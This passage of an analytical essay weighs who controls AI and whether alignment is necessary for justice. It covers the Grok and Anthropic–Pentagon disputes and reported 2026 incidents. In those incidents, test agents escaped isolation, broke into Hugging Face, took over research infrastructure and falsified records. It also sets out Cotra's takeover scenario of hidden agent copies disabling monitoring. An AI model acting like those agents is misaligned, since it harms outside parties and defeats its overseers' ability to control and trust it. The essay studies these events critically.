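| System prompt and filters | Add instructions, as business customers; look for ways round them, as users | Prevent the company from changing them overnight |
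| Access terms | Negotiate, sue or go to a competitor | Make the company serve them |

Governments can do more than the table shows, because they can pass laws about any of these stages. Most people affected by a model have only what the middle column lists.

Alignment researchers rarely specify whose values should count. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 91 per cent did not name a group whose values the system should follow, and 82 per cent used people's preferences as a proxy for their values.

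These percentages are unreliable. Smart and colleagues built their sample from papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training on human preferences, so it was bound to include many papers about preferences. They report average agreement between raters of about 85 per cent, but the figures in their table average about 70. On whether a paper defined values, two raters agreed 75 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance when most papers get the same answer. Still, in a paper that Smart and colleagues quote, OpenAI researchers admitted that their method aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

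### When the operator is satisfied and others are not

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish social alignment from direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals. Direct alignment is close to intent alignment, though it also covers failures in carrying out a goal. In one of their examples, Ted removes race from the data that train his résumé-screening program, but the program picks up race from names, addresses and schools. This is a direct failure because Ted wanted to avoid bias. In their example of a social failure, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it increases political polarisation, and does not change it.

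Korinek and Balwit also describe a version in which the polarisation dismays Mark. They count that version as a direct failure because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and its effects on the public are the same in both versions, so whether intent alignment has failed depends only on how Mark feels about the polarisation.

The two kinds of alignment differ because of *externalities*, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and receive no compensation. Examples include surveillance, manipulation, unfair discrimination, and lower wages when AI replaces workers faster than new jobs appear. Externalities can also be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits society far more than its developer. Social alignment requires a system to give these effects the weight that society would give them, which can still allow some harm.

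It's hard to say what weight society would give different people's interests. Suppose a system can leave three people with levels of well-being of 10, 10 and 1, or of 6, 6 and 5. Adding up well-being favours the first outcome, with a total of 21 against 17, while caring most about the worst-off person favours the second. Voting may not settle the matter either. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few reasonable conditions, the only way of combining people's rankings that always avoids such trouble is to let one person dictate the result.

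Korinek and Balwit's solution is a weaker standard. They call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the choices on which society generally agrees, such as saving lives or not actively discriminating against minorities. Their definition doesn't cover questions that divide society. This is sensible, but it leaves out much of what the critics care about. People do not generally agree about policing, border control or who should pay for past injustice, so a system could take either side on these and still count as socially aligned. General agreement can also be unjust, especially towards a small group. They suggest that rights can protect people in such cases, but somebody has to decide which rights to include.

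They also warn against relying on a generous owner. A perfect altruist who controlled an AI system would solve the problem for as long as the altruist understood what society wanted. Once society's wishes changed, or the altruist misread them, the altruist would be a dictator.

### Friederich's case against alignment

Korinek and Balwit want both kinds of alignment, but the philosopher Simon Friederich argues that liberal democracies should not aim for intent alignment in AGI. An intent-aligned AGI would be far more capable than any human, so it would give its operators great power. They might use it well at first, for example to reduce poverty. But power could corrupt them, or other operators could replace them, and sooner or later somebody would abuse the system, perhaps as a weapon more versatile than a nuclear arsenal or to run a dictatorship that no rival or uprising could remove. A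 dictator might even hand the AGI so much authority that it ended up in control after all.

Friederich borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *transition risk*, which comes from a change and passes when the change is complete, and *state risk*, which lasts as long as a situation does. Misaligned AGI is mostly a transition risk, because the danger shrinks to almost nothing once people learn to build aligned systems and do so. Aligned AGI is a state risk, because the temptation to abuse it never goes away.

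If the chance of catastrophic abuse is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is 0.99^n, which is 37 per cent over a century and 5 per cent over three. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent for ever. Friederich's claim that abuse is almost certain in the long run therefore depends on institutions failing to keep reducing the risk.

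He considers several ways they might do so and trusts none of them. Competing operators could keep each other in check, but he doubts the balance would last. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when a bomb has gone off, whereas an AGI could attack covertly and deniably. A state could restrict access to elected leaders under strict rules, but an AGI aligned with a leader would be like an army that puts the leader's wishes above the constitution. A ban would be hard to define and enforce, and developers elsewhere could ignore it.

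Friederich grants that his individual scenarios are extremely speculative. He also concludes too quickly that capable AI would concentrate power. Obedient AI concentrates power only if a few people control it. If millions of people had comparable systems, obedient AI could spread power instead. This is a reason to worry about who owns AI as well as whether it obeys.

His alternative is a *symbiosis* between people and AGI systems that no particular person commands. The systems would respect human and civil rights, contribute to human welfare, and resist anyone who tried to take them over. He compares them to a constitutional court and to universities, whose norms help them resist powerful people who want convenient findings. Companies could still own and profit from them under close public supervision, as private firms do in some countries' electricity systems. Democracies might then offer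 other countries access on condition that they adopt democratic norms and human rights.

However, a system that can resist a dictator can also resist a reformer. If the designers make a mistake about rights, or later generations want to change the rules, the system has to distinguish legitimate change from a takeover, and people who fear loss of control fear that its judgement will be bad. Friederich acknowledges that such systems could develop unexpected preferences, perhaps about where people live or how markets work, and that rushing to build them before undemocratic states do would be very dangerous if misalignment is the greater risk. The plan would also have to start with today's companies, which want systems that do what their producers or customers ask. Friederich argues persuasively that obedient systems are dangerous, but he has not shown that systems designed to disobey would be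 safer.

### What people would buy with aligned AI

Ordinary people, like dictators, might use aligned AI in disappointing ways. Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, predicts that if alignment succeeds, people will use AI mostly to increase their own consumption, because alignment would in effect make them much richer and people mostly spend money on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, gifts and charity made up only 3.1 per cent of the median American household's spending. Barnett adds that people are many times richer than their ancestors but have not become selfless, and that most people eat meat even though many of them dislike causing animals to suffer.

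This usefully corrects the idea that aligned AI would pursue whatever is morally best, but it's less clear that it predicts a bad future. As Barnett himself says, a world in which everyone is rich and spends the money on themselves is not obviously worse than one in which everyone is rich and spends it on each other. His prediction is bad for those who have no money to spend, including animals and anyone the new wealth does not reach. It is about the owners of AI in particular only if they receive most of the gains.

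A household budget also leaves out taxes. People vote for schools, pensions and hospitals that they would never pay for through charity, so private giving understates what a society does for others. And if total income grew a hundredfold, the gifts would exceed three times today's entire income even if people still gave away only 3.1 per cent. But the givers would choose the recipients, who would have no right to the money. Somebody who thinks wealth creates obligations will find that inadequate, however large the sums.

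### A censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann, writing about systems that already exist, argue that alignment methods are *dual-use*, meaning that the same technique can protect people or harm them. The training that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre. Research that makes such refusals harder to bypass helps censors as much as safety teams.

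The best evidence comes from China, where rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Developers reportedly must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models give safe answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the models must decline. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

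Some Western models also give censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese. Their developers may not have intended this, since Chinese censorship had already shaped the text available for training. So a government can influence a model without controlling the company that makes it, but this case shows the effect of censoring text more than the effect of alignment research.

Ball and Hackemann count alignment as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. The human rights test is fairly clear, but the second test could cover many ordinary commercial decisions, such as making a chatbot promote its maker's products.

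Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. Reports have linked chatbots to suicides. Criminals and terrorists could use models without safeguards, and the stakes will rise as systems act with less supervision. Ending alignment research would also take little away from censors, who already have word lists and can simply ban foreign models. Ball and Hackemann recommend independent tests for political bias and suppressed information, and competition between many models so that nobody has to depend on one company's choices. Their paper shows that alignment methods already serve censorship, but it doesn't measure how much recent research has added to what censors could do before.

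In *Position*, a paper at the same conference, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that researchers use "AI alignment" for ideals that can conflict. These include reliably performing the task a system is given, not creating or worsening harmful social trends, and not pursuing goals that lead to a takeover from humans. A recommendation system can do its task perfectly while making people addicted. Reducing a model's false statements could protect the public from misinformation, but it might also make the model better at deceiving those who oversee it. Training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions.

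Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering training data, can help against both harmful social trends and takeover with little loss of performance. They deny that a single ideal could unify these aims, because an intervention can advance one and set back another. That doesn't follow, since doctors can aim at health even though a drug may help the heart and damage the kidneys. Their argument is also conceptual, and they propose experiments to measure the conflicts but report none. But it does give critics of alignment research a more precise complaint, that a company can truthfully announce that its model has become more aligned in the sense its customers pay for while the model becomes worse for everybody else.

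### Grok and its owner

In 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with on subjects such as birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Ball and Hackemann report that Grok's tone changed quickly afterwards. In May, in replies to unrelated questions, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk had strong views. Ball and Hackemann describe this as a deliberate realignment. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt, so the case does not show that Musk ordered it, but it does show how easily someone with access could change a public source of information.

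That summer an instruction encouraged Grok to be more "politically incorrect". It then produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Days later, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on topics like the war in Gaza. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do this. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion because it "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The company later told the model not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

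These were crude interventions, and the public noticed them because they went wrong. Better intent alignment would have prevented the praise of Hitler, which probably nobody at xAI wanted. It would also let an owner shift a model's politics without strange replies that reveal the change.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In its dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic wanted to restrict how a powerful customer used its model. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account from a court petition. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

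The quarrel became public in February 2026, when President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and sent formal notices on 4 March under two laws. Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action.

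Two courts reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of the laws. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found that the company had no hidden access to models in national security systems. She noted that Hegseth had earlier proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential rather than as a threat. But she accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

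On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. The judges did not question the company's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department may therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their department work, though other federal agencies may still buy it.

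Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

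The dispute weakens the claim that companies always give powerful customers whatever they want, since Anthropic risked a lot of business over two restrictions. But it supports the broader worry about control, because the outcome depended on a contract between two powerful organisations, and citizens had no vote on Anthropic's limits. A defender of the department can reasonably ask why a private company should decide what an elected government may lawfully do, and an opponent of mass surveillance can reply that the law permits too much. A company's refusal also does limited good if the customer can find a competitor with looser terms.

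### Rules that are meant to bind the owner

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which tells the model not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The reason given is that people who seized power used to need the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, whose refusal was a check that AI could remove. The constitution asks Claude to refuse as those people might have done. It tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It forbids Claude to help with the most extreme seizures of power, whatever the argument.

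But in the same document, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight. Claude may refuse to take part in serious wrongdoing by Anthropic, but it should not deceive the company, sabotage its work or resist retraining. So if Anthropic's leaders wanted a model that would help them take power, Claude could refuse to help, but it should not prevent them from training a more willing one. Anthropic has a good reason to accept this weakness, because nobody can yet verify that a model's values are sound enough to exempt it from correction. Friederich would accept the opposite danger, that people could not correct a model with bad values, and no wording of the constitution can avoid both. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models, and the company has others for specialised uses.

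The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues propose *law-following AI*, which would refuse to break the law even when its controller told it to. A human henchman may hesitate because he fears prison or has a conscience, but an obedient AI agent has neither reason. The law is a more legitimate guide than a company's own rules because elected legislatures write much of it, and courts already exist to settle its meaning. Law-following AI would help most against an owner who wants the system to commit fraud or an official who wants it to ignore a court.

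A law-following model would help much less where the law itself is the problem. The Defense Department asked for all *lawful* uses, so a model limited only by the law would have given it what it wanted. A law-following model in China would censor. A government that controls both the legislature and the AI can change the law first and then give the order. A private owner can remove the training that makes a model follow the law, unless some authority can detect and punish this.

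Another approach is to let the public write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on democratic control of technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region. They used an online platform called Polis to add statements and vote on one another's, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support across different groups of opinion, and turned them into a constitution.

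About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype. This was one experiment with a fairly small model, but it suggests that a company can't justify refusing public involvement just by saying it would ruin the product.

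The experiment let the public contribute, but Anthropic kept control. The company and its partner chose the participants and the method, and nothing obliged Anthropic to use the result. Anthropic later added a principle about disability to Claude's rules based on the exercise, but its own staff led the writing of the 2026 constitution. The requirement for broad support also excluded contested principles. Participants disagreed about whether the common good should come before individual liberty, so the public constitution included neither answer. A group whose grievance divides the public would have had the same difficulty getting it included.

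Public rules would bind an AI's owner only if the owner could not change them alone. An elected assembly or an independent body might have to approve each revision, and someone would have to check that the model in use had been trained on the approved version. The approving body would then share control of the system, so anyone who wanted to take control of the AI would have a reason to take control of that body too.

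## Why alignment may matter whoever owns the technology

Rules for an AI system have no effect if the system doesn't follow them, whether a company wrote them or an elected assembly did. This is the basis of the best reply to people who think alignment work should start with ownership. Public ownership would give citizens the right to decide what an AI system does, but they would also need the system to do it. The full argument has five steps:

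1. Companies or governments will build AI systems capable enough to defeat people's attempts to direct them.
2. Unless alignment work prevents it, some of these systems will act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them.
3. If this happens on a very large scale and nobody can reverse it, no distribution of power among humans survives, just or unjust.
4. So a just distribution of power, in a world with such systems, requires systems that people can control.
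5. People cannot control very capable systems without alignment, so justice requires alignment too.

The conclusion is only that alignment is necessary for justice. Alignment isn't enough by itself, because a dictator who wanted to rule through AI would need controllable systems as much as a democracy would.

Critics dispute different steps of this argument. Some doubt that AI could defeat attempts to direct it, because they expect machines to keep depending on people for electricity and parts. Others doubt that it would turn against everyone, because they see no reason for a machine to want power. People who think alignment is impossible reject the last step, as do those who would rely on containing AI systems or not building them. The claim that no distribution of power would survive a loss of control is harder to deny, because votes, shares and property matter only while somebody can enforce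 them. But this is true only if the loss of control is very large. If agents escaped control in one company's data centre, governments could still enforce laws and property rights.

Most critics of concentrated power can accept that a just world needs controllable AI and still think that unjust control of it is the more likely problem.

### Why the argument does not depend on future generations

The necessity argument works without counting the people who could live in the future, though longtermists often emphasise how many there could be. If the transition comes within years or a few decades, most of the people at risk are alive now. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next ten years above 10 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

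The argument should also matter to somebody who puts the worst off first. An AI system that nobody could stop would threaten rich and poor alike, since savings, second homes and private guards would be little use against it. A smaller failure, such as one that shut down payments or hospitals for a month, would probably hurt poor people most, because they have less to fall back on. They therefore have at least as much reason as the rich to want controllable AI. They may still need other things more than alignment research, since many of them face a greater risk of dying from something else this year.

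### Whether owners have as much to lose as everyone else

Some people who fear AI make a stronger claim, that almost everything about the future depends on whether people build superintelligent AI before they learn to align it. On this view, if they do, everyone dies, including the heads of the AI companies. If alignment comes first, everyone gets a wonderful world, and the head of OpenAI doesn't get a noticeably better one than anybody else. Money and power would then be useless now except for influencing which comes first. People who hold this view see those racing to build AI as confused rather than wicked, so they want to explain the mistake to them, not defeat them.

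This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks owners are safe from the dangers they create, but its claim about success is weak. An intent-aligned system does what its controllers want, and they may not want to share the gains. Even if everybody gained something, owners could gain far more, which would make them willing to take larger risks.

Suppose an owner and a worker each value their present life at 50. If AI goes well, the owner's life will be worth 100 and the worker's 52. If it goes badly, both will die, which counts as 0. The owner should accept any chance of disaster below 50 per cent, but the worker should refuse any chance above about 4 per cent. Although a disaster would kill them both, they have very different interests in how much risk to take.

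Defenders can reply that extra wealth would mean little in a world where everyone had all they wanted. That may be true, but it assumes that the owners would share enough to create such a world, and the critics doubt they would.

### The Hugging Face incident

Until 2026, most evidence about loss of control came from thought experiments and small laboratory tests. That changed in July, during OpenAI's tests of how well its models could attack software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI gave each AI agent (a model that can act on a computer) a program to break into and a hidden piece of data to retrieve as proof. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it applied weaker safeguards than it does to its released products.

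Many of the agents found unauthorised ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They also took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents had discovered a general way to cheat within hours, although Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the models were looking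 for answers to the test. The agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

The test itself probably contributed. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system had become more common during an earlier training run, and that the training had then reinforced them.

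In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged the limits they were breaking. One described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong version of the investigation, reports that another agent refused to take part after concluding that the activity was malicious. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. Agents had falsified part of the record in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, though mostly in small, obvious trials. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

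OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An internal team saw some of the unauthorised messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise the messages were significant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began.

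### Incidents disclosed since July

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure policy, including one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". On 20 September, a research model got limited internet access during training. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

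ITHome reports that OpenAI also says it requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, although this slows its releases. Because slower releases delay income, this requirement is some evidence that owners have their own reasons to care about alignment, at least when a failure would embarrass them or harm their customers. Inc. Russia mentions reports that a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was delayed, but OpenAI has not confirmed that any delay was linked to the incidents.

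Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all during tests that it had connected to the internet by mistake. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, a model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.

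These incidents may be growing more common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with 10.5 at the previous peak in March. But companies were using more agents and journalists were paying more attention, so the count could have risen even if each agent had become safer.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents as evidence of "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that every large developer faces such risks and that the suit singles out one company. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations study its models and systems. However, one of them, Apollo Research, may examine only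 models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

Some people have started to blame rogue AI for problems it didn't cause. In November, computer failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator. The Homeland Security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible, but IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary causes, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

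### How close the incidents came to catastrophe

In September, a United Nations panel defined loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's July agents arguably met that definition for several days. But the necessity argument depends on a loss of control that nobody can reverse, and OpenAI stopped these agents. Nobody has reported any deaths, or that the agents, whose goal was to pass a test, sought power for its own sake.

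Breakthrough Journal adds that every prominent incident involved models in training or testing, often with safeguards switched off, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. It compares these tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits to find its weaknesses. This is a fair warning against treating the July agents as typical of the chatbots people use. But a test flight is reassuring only if the aircraft stays in the test area, and these agents reached other companies' computers. Models can also be dangerous before release, because OpenAI's employees already give them wide access to the company's internal systems.

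Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She compares the attack with the simple cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, and feels it was "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could then disable the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company delegated more of its work to these models, the group could gain control of it. Once governments and armies depended on the same systems, the group could take power over them too.

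Unlike many such stories, Cotra's describes each stage clearly enough for people to watch for it. But her "50%" is only an impression, since nobody knows how long the road to a takeover is. The later stages also require agents to keep a common purpose for months, while the July agents got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause. Cotra admits that they were not trying very hard to be stealthy. She thinks they easily could have, but this is a guess about agents with different aims.

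The most important facts are still missing: whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused their behaviour. METR has asked for investigations into both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Developers may also be overlooking some incidents. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

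The incidents are therefore good evidence that capable agents sometimes act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them, but much weaker evidence about whether such agents would seek, win and keep power over humanity.

### Whether capable systems would seek power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the best-known argument that AI agents would seek power over humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith predicts that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He expects aligned agents to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He predicts that some of the misaligned agents will seek power, and that their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

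The prediction about power usually relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as survival, money and power, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeed, they will permanently disempower humanity.

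Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim about permanent disempowerment, which is far stronger than the claim that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

One defence of the stronger claim is that training gives AI systems the wrong goals. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people tell a machine to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments. Thorstad replies that this might happen with a machine that understood only its instructions, but that language models understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours, and it refused for the right reasons.

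Another defence is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues showing that, for most possible sets of values, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose shutting down leads to one state, while staying on lets an agent choose among three others. If the four states are given different values at random, shutdown will have the highest value only a quarter of the time, so an agent that can stay in whichever state it likes best will usually avoid shutdown.

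Thorstad answers by replacing the shutdown state with nine harmless ones, such as counting nine different kinds of imaginary sheep, and letting the agent move freely among them but never leave. A harmless state then has the highest value in nine cases out of twelve. If this change would work on a real agent, the danger is easy to remove. If a clever agent would see that all nine states are much the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict its behaviour. Also, nobody assigns values to an AI system at random. A well-brought-up person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the road.

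This is a convincing criticism of the theorem as a forecast. But the values that training actually produces are what matter, and the July incident is a problem for Thorstad because OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack. GPT-4o gave the right answer to a question about morality, but machines, like people, can understand morality without acting on it. Many of the July agents reached the right answer in their reasoning and then acted against it.

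The necessity argument also doesn't require many kinds of agent to seek power, since one sufficiently capable group could be enough. Thorstad has shown that intelligence and goals don't lead almost automatically to catastrophe, but he hasn't shown, or claimed to show, that catastrophe is improbable. He thinks policies on this scale need a correspondingly strong argument, and that doubts about AI risk make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive. Price and Connelly would put the burden of proof on those who want to ignore the danger.

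### Physical limits and human checkpoints

Even an AI system that wanted power would need electricity, chips and people to maintain its machines. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the American magazine Noema soon after the extinction statement of 2023. One species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argued that none of these applied to AI, because humans supply its resources, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate is up to us. A superintelligent system would presumably see that it depended on people and try to preserve them.

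Richards and colleagues conceded that this could change if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. But they expected that to take a long time, partly because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. They saw each major step as a "checkpoint" where people could notice the danger and intervene. They did not rule out extinction and supported some research on it, but they argued that it should not be a global priority.

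An AI system that depended on human workers would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to share power with them. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and still did not share power with them. The necessity argument is about who holds power, so it can succeed even if nobody dies. Cotra's story also does not require an army of robots, because the humans in it keep supplying the computing power without knowing what it supports.

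Checkpoints are useful only if people notice them and stop. OpenAI overlooked warning signs for weeks in its own systems, although it had more information than any government. It did better in September, when it halted training for 11 days. Competition could also make it harder to stop at later checkpoints, since each further step towards automation would be profitable for whoever took it first. Critics of corporate power make this argument about competition, and it is one of the best arguments for worrying about loss of control.

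Still, Richards and colleagues are right that physical limits would slow a takeover. Software can copy itself in seconds, but a chip factory takes years to build. This makes a sudden, complete takeover less likely than a gradual one and gives people a chance to learn from failures like those of 2026.

### "Neither solvable nor sufficient"

Even if the danger is real, alignment may be the wrong remedy. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody can guarantee it in general, and that it would not make society safe anyway.

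Großmann first questions what systems should align *with*, since human values conflict and change. AI can itself change them, for example by making people more willing to let machines decide. We also cannot identify misalignment from bad results. If an AI system had invented the design behind today's language models in 2000, its makers would have been delighted. If models built on that design later did terrible damage, it would be odd to conclude that the original system had been misaligned.

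This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to align AI with human values as a whole. It's a smaller problem for the necessity argument, which requires systems to stay within their authorised limits and stop when told to. That requirement was clear enough in July. Großmann himself quotes an agent that noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside its intended scope, then justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

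His case that alignment is not solvable starts with mathematical results. No general procedure can decide whether a sufficiently flexible program will always satisfy a given safety property. Testing can't settle this either, because finitely many tests cannot cover an unlimited range of situations. Monitoring may miss harm, and training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions. Training also relies on imperfect measures of what people want, so a model can learn to score well without learning the intended goal.

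Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that people can solve narrow alignment problems. Engineers cannot verify every possible program, but they can verify some and avoid building the kinds they cannot check, so risk could still fall without a general guarantee.

He answers this well by pointing out that rare failures add up. If each use of a system has an independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 63 per cent. That would be tolerable if each failure wasted an hour's work, but not if a single failure could be irreversible. Alignment research could be valuable because, if it reduced the failure rate to one in a billion, the chance of a failure in a million uses would fall to 0.1 per cent.

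If even that were too dangerous, or if nobody could achieve it, the sensible conclusion would be to avoid building such systems, as some proposals to slow development recommend, rather than to build them and work only on distributing their benefits fairly. Großmann's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that alignment will make capable AI safe enough to build, but control would still be needed.

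Großmann's claim that alignment is *not sufficient* is the most persuasive. A policing program can send more officers to one area, record more crime because they are there, and then send still more. The result can be unfair even if no single decision is malicious. Agents that each behave well can also behave badly as a group. In one experiment he cites, Shen and colleagues found that models trained to follow Claude's constitution achieved business goals more effectively in organisations than alone, but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann admits that such studies don't establish that each agent was perfectly aligned to begin with.

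People who make the necessity argument can accept all of this, since they claim only that a just world needs alignment, not that alignment is enough. Großmann agrees that alignment remains "an important form of risk control". He mainly objects to waiting until somebody solves it once and for all. He wants governments and companies to spend money now on reducing harm and on helping institutions withstand AI's effects.

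### How much alignment work the argument supports

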